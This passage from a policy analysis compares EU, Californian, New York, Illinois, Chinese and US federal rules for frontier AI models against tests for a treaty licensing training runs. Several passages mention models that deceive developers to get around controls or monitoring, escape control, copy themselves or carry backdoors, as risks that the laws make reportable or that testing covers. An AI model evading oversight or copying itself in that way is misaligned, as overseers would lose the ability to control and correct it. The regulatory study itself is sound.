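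Commercial pressure adds to this, because few companies with many European customers would launch a model over the AI Office's objections and risk having to withdraw it weeks later. The Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, partly to "ensure timely market placement", which gives providers a reason to settle any disagreement before launch. These companies may therefore behave much as if they needed permission.

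This is a good description of how a large company might approach a release in Europe, but it fits less well when the authority is slow or short of staff. An unanswered notice does not delay a launch, so officials have to find grounds to intervene in time, possibly before they have seen the model report. An urgent ban also requires evidence of an infringement, so they could not use one just to gain time to study a model that worries them.

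In some cases, recalling a model after release is a poor substitute for requiring permission beforehand. A provider that publishes a model's weights for download can take down its own copy, but it cannot delete copies that others have downloaded. The European Commission accepts that measures may be harder to carry out after an open release and suggests that providers may need to deal with the risks beforehand, but the Act leaves that decision to the provider.

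The Act differs most from a licence in that its duties apply when a company offers a model on the EU market. They can reach a Californian company that sells in Europe, which a purely territorial licensing law might miss, and the prospect of losing European customers gives the Commission influence over such a company. But the company can avoid these duties by staying out of that market, and so can a lab in France. The drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Miotti and Wasil address whether the training run happens at all. To control that, the EU would need a new rule requiring anyone training a model on its territory to wait for approval, whether or not they ever offered the model to a European customer.

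## California, New York and Illinois: disclosure, registration and audit

The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish how they manage risk. New York and Illinois will also require the largest developers to register, and Illinois will require them to hire an independent auditor. None of these laws requires developers to report individual training runs, so the states may never learn of a large one, whereas the European Commission should learn of it at around the time it starts.

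The three laws have nearly identical definitions and core duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

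The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
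| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### What California requires, and when

California's S.B. 53 centers on a frontier AI framework that each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights.

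The company must also explain how it reviews risks when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but it doesn't have to explain how it decides to start a training run.

The second document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it releases a new model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, as long as they keep the originals for five years. They don't have to reveal how much compute they used, which is the first thing the EU asks for.

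Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their own. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

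The definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a thief could copy an entire frontier model without triggering a report under that heading. Loss of control over a model has the same condition. Harm is not required when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

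A hypothetical San Francisco company that already counts as a large frontier developer trains a new model from 1 March to 30 June 2027 and releases it on 1 September. Before training starts, California requires nothing from the company about this run, although its general framework is already online. During training, it would have to report only if an incident occurred. In July, its staff start using the model, and the company assesses the risks of that use. If it sent its last quarterly summary at the end of June, the next is due at the end of September, four weeks after the model's release. The company publishes the transparency report on the day of release. No official has approved the training or the release, and the state may not have known about the model until that day.

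Under AGORA's text, a company training its first frontier model has no duties until training begins, because it becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intention, so a company there could argue that the law does not cover it until the run passes 10^26 FLOP.

Officials might still hear about a dangerous run from an employee. S.B. 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, which they can do at any stage. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act before it took its final form, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

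Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU AI Act. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so if a company has promised not to release models above a certain level of risk, breaking that promise is illegal, but California cannot require the company to make it.

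### The ban that New York repealed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set an external standard. A large developer could not deploy a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, which preserves the 2025 text. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Officials could ask to see its safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The fine for a first violation could reach $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026).

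Even this was not a licence, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and needed no one's approval to go ahead. But the Attorney General could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable, even if the company's own framework allowed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with one close to California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accurately described the bill in July 2025 as one that would bar some risky releases, but that description is now out of date.

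The law no longer includes the ban on unreasonable risk or the duty to keep repeatable test records. The original article was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, so the ban was in force for at most eight days.

The penalties are also lower. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### New York's register

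The amendment added a disclosure requirement that California lacks. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. Developers file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers.

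The statement mostly describes the company, giving its names and addresses, three contacts, and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. Within those two years, it could train several models under one statement.

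Large developers also share the office's running costs. A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any fees it owes. The fine for a full year without filing would be $365,000, although the law also allows other penalties.

A company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training a frontier model. Strictly, then, it needs to have filed only from the start of its first frontier training run, though a cautious company would file earlier.

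The office will also receive incident reports. The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The office also has more control than California's over the quarterly summaries on internal deployment, because a developer needs its agreement to use a different schedule.

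### Could registration become a licence by regulation?

The wording looks like that of a licensing law, since it bars anyone who has not completed a procedure from carrying out an activity. The office also has some room to make the procedure more demanding. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Its examples are providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

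The office could try to use these powers to give New York an advance notification duty for training runs without a new statute. It could issue a rule requiring the statement to list every planned run above 10^26 FLOP, with a start date and a compute estimate. A new run would then be a material change, and the company would not have a current statement until it renewed it.

The law covers developing models as well as releasing them, and it expressly allows additional reporting. The office could reasonably cite both points if a developer objected that the law lists what a disclosure statement must identify and that training plans are a different kind of information.

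Turning this filing requirement into a licence would be much harder. The law does not let the office refuse a statement, attach conditions to it, or suspend or withdraw it because a model is dangerous. A company must file the statement and pay its share, but it does not need the office to accept the statement. The office could probably treat an incomplete form as not filed, but that would delay the company only until it completed the form.

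If the office made filing depend on its approval of a training run, the developer could ask a court to strike down the rule. The rulemaking clause lets the office implement the act and add reporting requirements, but not forbid training. The developer could also point out that the legislature repealed a ban on risky releases. The office cannot change the compute threshold, the revenue threshold or the daily fine by rule, because the statute sets all three.

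Registration could therefore grow into notification by regulation, but a licence would need another vote in the legislature.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. It began as S.B. 315 and is now Public Act 104-0538. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes a register much like New York's. The agency can decide what information the disclosure statement must contain, but the act has no general rulemaking clause like New York's, so it offers less support for new reporting duties. (CSIS lists 15 days for most incident reports in Illinois. The enacted text sets 72 hours.)

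The audit requirement is new. A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Under the act, the developer chooses its own auditor, and there is no list of approved auditors. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

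The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read the materials on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make the redactions the act permits.

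An auditor could find, for example, that a company promised in its framework to test its model for biological weapons risks before each release, but skipped the test. The company could then face a penalty for breaking its framework. An auditor who thought the promised test was too easy would have no clear ground for finding the company non-compliant, because the act sets no minimum difficulty. The auditor does not have to test the model, although CSIS describes the requirement as third-party evaluation.

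The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that the infrastructure for credible audits doesn't exist in Illinois or anywhere else. The 18 months between the signing and the first audit duty give audit firms some time to build it. Even with the ban on financial interests, they may still struggle to be independent in practice, because an auditor with very few possible clients has a strong reason to keep each of them.

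### The three laws against the seven tests

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated: California's requires transparency, New York's creates an oversight office and Illinois's requires an audit. A large developer active in all three states will have to obey all three laws, so it makes sense to test the strongest provision on each point.

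| Test | Strongest provision | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Registration of the company in New York and Illinois, with no report on individual runs | No |
| Content | Frameworks, risk summaries and audit reports, without code, training data or a compute estimate | No |
| Permission | None | No |
| Power to stop | Fines, but no power to order a halt | No |
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Barely |
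| Inspection | Access to documents for a private auditor in Illinois | Barely |
| Onward reporting | Sharing of incident reports with the federal government, and of internal-use summaries in New York | Partly |

The laws do poorly on these tests partly because they were written for another purpose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the Washington think tank the American Enterprise Institute, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would need little of that, but it would need a great deal of information about training runs that is not collected under the three laws.

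The EU can remove a dangerous model from its market, but none of the three states gives its AI office a comparable power. S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a "kill switch" to shut down models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

Coverage starts at 100 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether, and 10,000 times the level at which their monitoring would begin. The laws also have gaps above the threshold. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and a public research consortium called Empire AI. S.B. 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for military work. All three laws exclude lawful federal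 activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to the federal government and to bodies within the state, but mention no foreign or international recipient. This need not prevent onward reporting under a treaty, because the United States would be the party to it and a federal office could pass the reports on if federal law allowed it. New York's law refers more loosely to "other governmental entities". A lawyer might argue that this includes a foreign government, but it would be harder to argue that it includes an international body.

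In California and New York, officials may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own, and developers can then follow that rule instead. In Illinois, following a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole act, but the rule must also require independent audits. If Congress passed legislation to implement a treaty, it could write the reporting rules to qualify for designation and spare companies some duplicate paperwork.

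The filings required by the three laws would not provide enough information even for a treaty that required only declarations. A federal office that collected all of them still could not tell how many large training runs had taken place, when they began or how much compute they used. The New York rule imagined above would provide much of this information for large developers active in New York. Whether individual US states could take on treaty work at all is a separate legal question.

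### Disclosure as a step towards licensing

Supporters of licensing can still see these laws as useful preparation. An office approving models would need to know which tests are informative, what safeguards are normal, and how often things go wrong despite them. Frameworks and transparency reports let officials compare how companies answer these questions. Incident reports can show where a risk assessment missed something, and the audits should create a group of outsiders who know how the companies' safety procedures work.

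The laws also require officials to advise legislators regularly on possible changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered. The New York office must include any recommended changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028, and Illinois must do the same from 2029. In the findings of S.B. 53, California's legislature calls for "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and accepts that further legislation may be needed later for smaller companies.

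This evidence would be more useful for some treaties than for others. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is, so years of risk assessments and incident reports would help them. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, inspectors would review training code and check the size of a training run, and five years of reading frameworks would give an official little practice at either.

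Critics reply that the developers are writing the standard they will be held to. Legislators nearly concede this in the findings of both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act, which describe frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted. CSIS finds that modest laws mirroring industry practice passed while stricter proposals failed. Legislators dropped mandatory third-party evaluation from both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act, in New York's case after fierce opposition. In the European debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

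The rules on changing a framework support the critics. In all three states, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If a new model exceeded one of the company's risk thresholds, the company could raise the threshold, release the model, and publicly explain the change up to a month later, probably without breaking its framework. It would still have to avoid misleading statements and describe its risk assessment in the transparency report, so it could not easily hide the result. Because of the penalties, companies may also be tempted to make vague promises, since specific ones are easier to break.

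The leading developers have backed this approach. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". This support suggests that the laws require little that these companies were unwilling to do. It doesn't show that the laws are worthless, because a company that already tests its models carefully has good reason to want its competitors to do the same, and Illinois's audit is a real addition to what California requires.

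The critics have the stronger argument about the standards. A future licensing office that took its criteria from today's frameworks would be using rules that the applicants wrote. Missing evidence is also probably not the main obstacle to stricter laws. In 2025, before any of these disclosures existed, New York's legislature wrote an outside standard in a single sentence, but it was removed in negotiations with the governor. Newsom's veto of S.B. 1047 is a partial counterexample, because he argued that smaller models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy.

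The disclosures would be better preparation for a licence if officials could check them. Officials now mostly receive summaries and redacted reports, which show what a company concluded but not whether its tests support the conclusion. The repealed RAISE text contains a remedy that is much less demanding than licensing. If developers again had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and officials could demand to see those records, a licensing office would start with evidence it could verify.

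## China: algorithm filing and approval before public launch

Unlike the EU and the three US states, China requires companies to get official approval before they launch chatbots and similar AI services for the mainland public. This approval comes after training, and a company that only wants to train a model, however large, needs no permission under these rules.

English-language accounts often treat two Chinese procedures as one, partly because officials use the same word, *beian* (备案), for both. Algorithm filing dates from 2022 and records a service. Generative AI registration grew out of rules from 2023 and works as a licence to launch. Many public chatbots go through both.

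### Algorithm filing is a record

The 2022 rules mainly cover algorithms that choose what people see online, such as news feeds and search rankings, but also cover algorithms that generate content. Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022, scholarly translation by DigiChina). In practice, these are services that could influence what many people think or get them to act together.

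The provider must file its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish within 10 working days of starting the service. If the materials are complete, the regulator must accept the filing within 30 working days and issue a number, which the provider displays on its website or app. The only ground for refusal given in the article is missing materials.

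The algorithm filing is a notification rather than a licence, because a company can launch first and keep its service running while it waits for a reply. For example, a company that launches a video feed on 1 September 2027 could file in mid-September and hear back in late October or later.

The filing is also fairly shallow. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found from the filing system's user manual that companies must list their data sets but apparently don't have to give officials direct access to their code. The self-assessment could range from cursory to comprehensive. A company that doesn't file gets a warning and a deadline. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a suspension of updates and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000.

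### How registration became a licence

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions, but it does not mention approval. Article 23 requires a permit only where another law or regulation does. The text alone could be read as allowing a company to launch a chatbot and complete the assessment and filing afterwards.

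Practice turned out differently. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. As Bit Wise reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the lawyers described a second and much harder procedure that runs alongside algorithm filing. It goes roughly like this:

1. The company usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first.
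2. It tests its model and submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, so that the model can face official questions before the public sees it.
4. If the CAC is not satisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
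5. The national CAC completes the registration, and the service receives a number.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to Beijing, and both may be true in different provinces. Some had heard that outside agencies do the testing. The lawyers also disagreed about whether the company or the CAC starts the process.

Scholars have disagreed about what to call it. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely have to register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. For public chatbots, the lawyers' account supports Sheehan. The CAC can keep a product offline just by not finishing its review, and the Interim Measures set no deadline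 for that review. (The limit of 30 working days belongs to algorithm filing.)

App stores help enforce the wait before launch. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes how major stores began checking generative AI apps for compliance before listing them. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A small developer might escape the CAC's notice for a while, but would find it hard to reach many iPhone users without going through Apple.

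Still, this licensing requirement rests on the regulator's practice, which makes it weaker. One of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and reapply. A refusal therefore looks like an indefinite delay, and the company may never receive a formal decision. The procedure has also kept changing. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline it and reduce companies' compliance costs. Other treaty members might want a firmer requirement than one the regulator can relax without changing the text of any law.

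### The lighter route for apps built on a registered model

Many companies build apps that send users' questions to someone else's model instead of running their own. If that model is already registered, the app can use a lighter procedure called *dengji* (登记), which local CAC offices handle. *Dengji* also translates as "registration", which adds to the confusion in English. Zhang's description may fit this procedure better than the full one.

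The Cyberspace Administration of China's November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, distinguishes two procedures. Services with their own models complete the full procedure at the national office, while apps that directly call a registered model go through *dengji*. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full procedure and 955 apps had completed *dengji*. Both must prominently display which model they use and its number.

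The consultancy AppInChina, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, suggests choosing between the two procedures by asking who controls the model. A company that fine-tunes a model, or runs a free open-source model on its own servers, probably needs the full procedure even if it did none of the original training. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so it makes sense to examine the changed model again. The EU, by contrast, mostly leaves companies that fine-tune another developer's model outside its rules.

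### What triggers the review

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The Measures therefore do not cover research, internal deployment or services sold only abroad.

Article 17 requires a security assessment only if the service can also influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials seem to read this condition broadly. According to Bit Wise, it covers typical chatbots and image generators, including those that customers reach through an API, and may extend to some products meant only for businesses.

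China's filing and approval rules apply to models offered to the public, regardless of compute. A small public chatbot needs the full review, while a far larger model that stays inside a laboratory needs none.

Suppose a Hangzhou company carries out the same training run as in the French example (1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, from 1 March to 30 June 2027) and hopes to open the model to the Chinese public on 1 September. The company has no duties to the CAC before or during training, or in July when its own engineers start using the model. It does have to apply before September, and if the CAC still wants changes on 1 September, the launch has to wait. In the meantime the company can keep using the model internally and, as far as these measures are concerned, sell it in Singapore. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first for this reason.

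It is less clear whether the Interim Measures cover publishing the model's weights, because they regulate services and a file that anyone can download is not obviously a service. A company that later ran the downloaded model for the Chinese public would need to register.

The rules also apply to foreign companies that serve the mainland public. If a foreign service breaks them, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service.

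### What the reviewers test

All the lawyers Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the main concern. The CAC does not publish its own test questions, but there is a national standard for the tests that companies should run. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups:

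| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health |
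| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions and read the model's answers, then draw at least 1,000 for automated checks. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks.

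Two separate tests measure refusals, each with at least 300 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second test includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

The standard also sets rules for training. Companies must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. The authorities would normally check compliance with these rules only when the company applies to launch.

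The standard is formally only recommended, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so a company would be unwise to ignore it. An earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had nearly the same pass marks and told companies to submit their assessment report when they filed. If a company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report.

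### What the newer rules add on catastrophic risk

The 2024 version also directed companies to pay close attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 national standard has no such clause among its main requirements, and its list of 31 risks does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably count as content that the law prohibits, but a company could fill its question bank without including any questions about them.

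TC260 discusses these dangers at greater length in a separate series of guidance documents, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the familiar focus on content. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of progress may escape human control. The document also includes guidelines for developing models, principles for grading risks, and a framework for managing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

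The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies, so it could have some influence over registration. However, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. If officials don't yet have regular tests for backdoors, they are unlikely to have a reliable test for whether a model resists its developer's control.

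China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment raised fines for cybersecurity violations and extended the law's reach abroad (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and, in the law firm Haynes Boone's translation, to strengthen "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision". The article is of limited use for a treaty because it addresses the state and gives companies nothing specific to do. The research organisation Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the article creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

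China still has no single national AI statute, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up work on one and promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which could include training. There is no timetable, and without a published government draft it is unclear whether the law would require permission for anything.

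Official views of the danger are mixed. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted in a report that AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

### The Chinese rules against the seven tests

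| Test | What the Chinese rules provide | Do they meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Review before public launch, with no report before training | No |
| Content | Self-assessment, data-labelling rules, test questions and test accounts, without training code or a compute estimate | Partly |
| Permission | Approval in practice for public launch | For launch, but not for training |
| Power to stop | Withholding registration, suspending a service or blocking a foreign one | For services, but not for training |
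| Coverage | Services for the mainland public that can influence opinion | Barely |
| Inspection | Test access and technical help for Chinese authorities | Partly, since international inspectors have no right of access |
| Onward reporting | Public lists of registered services | Barely |

China's rules fit a licensing treaty better than the EU's in that they require approval before public launch, but their timing is worse, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may not learn of a model until the company wants to launch it. If a treaty required only declarations of training runs, registration would help little, because it does not require companies to report when they trained a model or how much compute they used.

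The gaps in coverage would matter a great deal because Scher and colleagues' agreement would require approval for Chinese military models, university experiments and companies' internal research systems if they were large enough. China does not currently require registration for any of these.

China's inspection rules would be easier to build on. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities and give them technical support. But officials must keep commercial and state secrets confidential and must not "unlawfully provide" them to others. China would need a new rule before it could lawfully send this information to an international body, let alone to the United States, as the agreement would require.

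### The wrong event and the wrong risks?

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China's Interim Measures lay a foundation for emergency preparedness, because they put frontier development under government oversight and require evaluations before deployment.

There is a good case for calling China's system the closest to a treaty licence. A Chinese official can delay a launch by leaving the application open, which officials in the EU and New York cannot do. China also already has much of what a licensing system needs: a national office, provincial branches, a routine for testing unreleased models, and companies that are used to waiting for approval. Most countries would have to build all of this from scratch.

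China requires a license at the wrong stage, public launch, and for the wrong risks. By the time the CAC first tests a model, the company has already trained it and may have been using it for months, and someone could already have stolen the weights. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the decisive step would come before training began.

The tests would also transfer poorly to treaty licensing. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for screening out offensive answers, but it would be reckless for screening out help with making pathogens, where a single good answer could be enough. Question banks also measure only what a model says. To find out whether an agent could break into a power company's network or copy itself to another computer, testers have to give it tools and watch what it does.

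Changing which risks the review covers seems easier than changing the event that triggers it. The CAC could add dangerous capabilities to its review, hire people who know how to test for them, and keep the rest of the procedure. That would bring China fairly close to the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, at least for models intended for the Chinese public, although the treaty's evaluators would start work during development.

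Moving the licence from launch to training would be a much bigger change. It would mean reversing the research exemption in Article 2 and going against stated policy. The Interim Measures encourage innovation in algorithms and chips, and Framework 3.0 warns about loss of control but still makes promoting AI development its first priority. The CAC's experience would also help less, because reading a chatbot's answers does little to prepare staff for checking training code or counting chips.

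## US federal review: approval in practice and bills to make it law

US officials, like those in China, now decide when some AI models are released to the public, although no statute expressly requires companies to ask them first. The executive order behind the US process disclaims any power to create a licence. Three bills before Congress would give the government legal power to block dangerous models, and one of them would turn the current practice into a formal licence.

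### From an executive order to an unpublished framework

Under a 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden's administration required developers to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced the reporting duty.

Trump's administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump backed away from a first proposal for an order on AI safety, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, but signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks agencies to design a review with these steps:

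1. A developer asks the government whether a model, which may still be under development, counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides this with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
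3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

Developers participate voluntarily. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still comply with the order. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does.

The order is mainly about cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. This focus explains why the order's threshold is based on hacking ability. The threshold leaves out a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens, regardless of its training compute.

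The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, but the government acted on individual models before they had finished. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. This ended public access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

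A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government has not published the framework.

### The September accord and its deadlines

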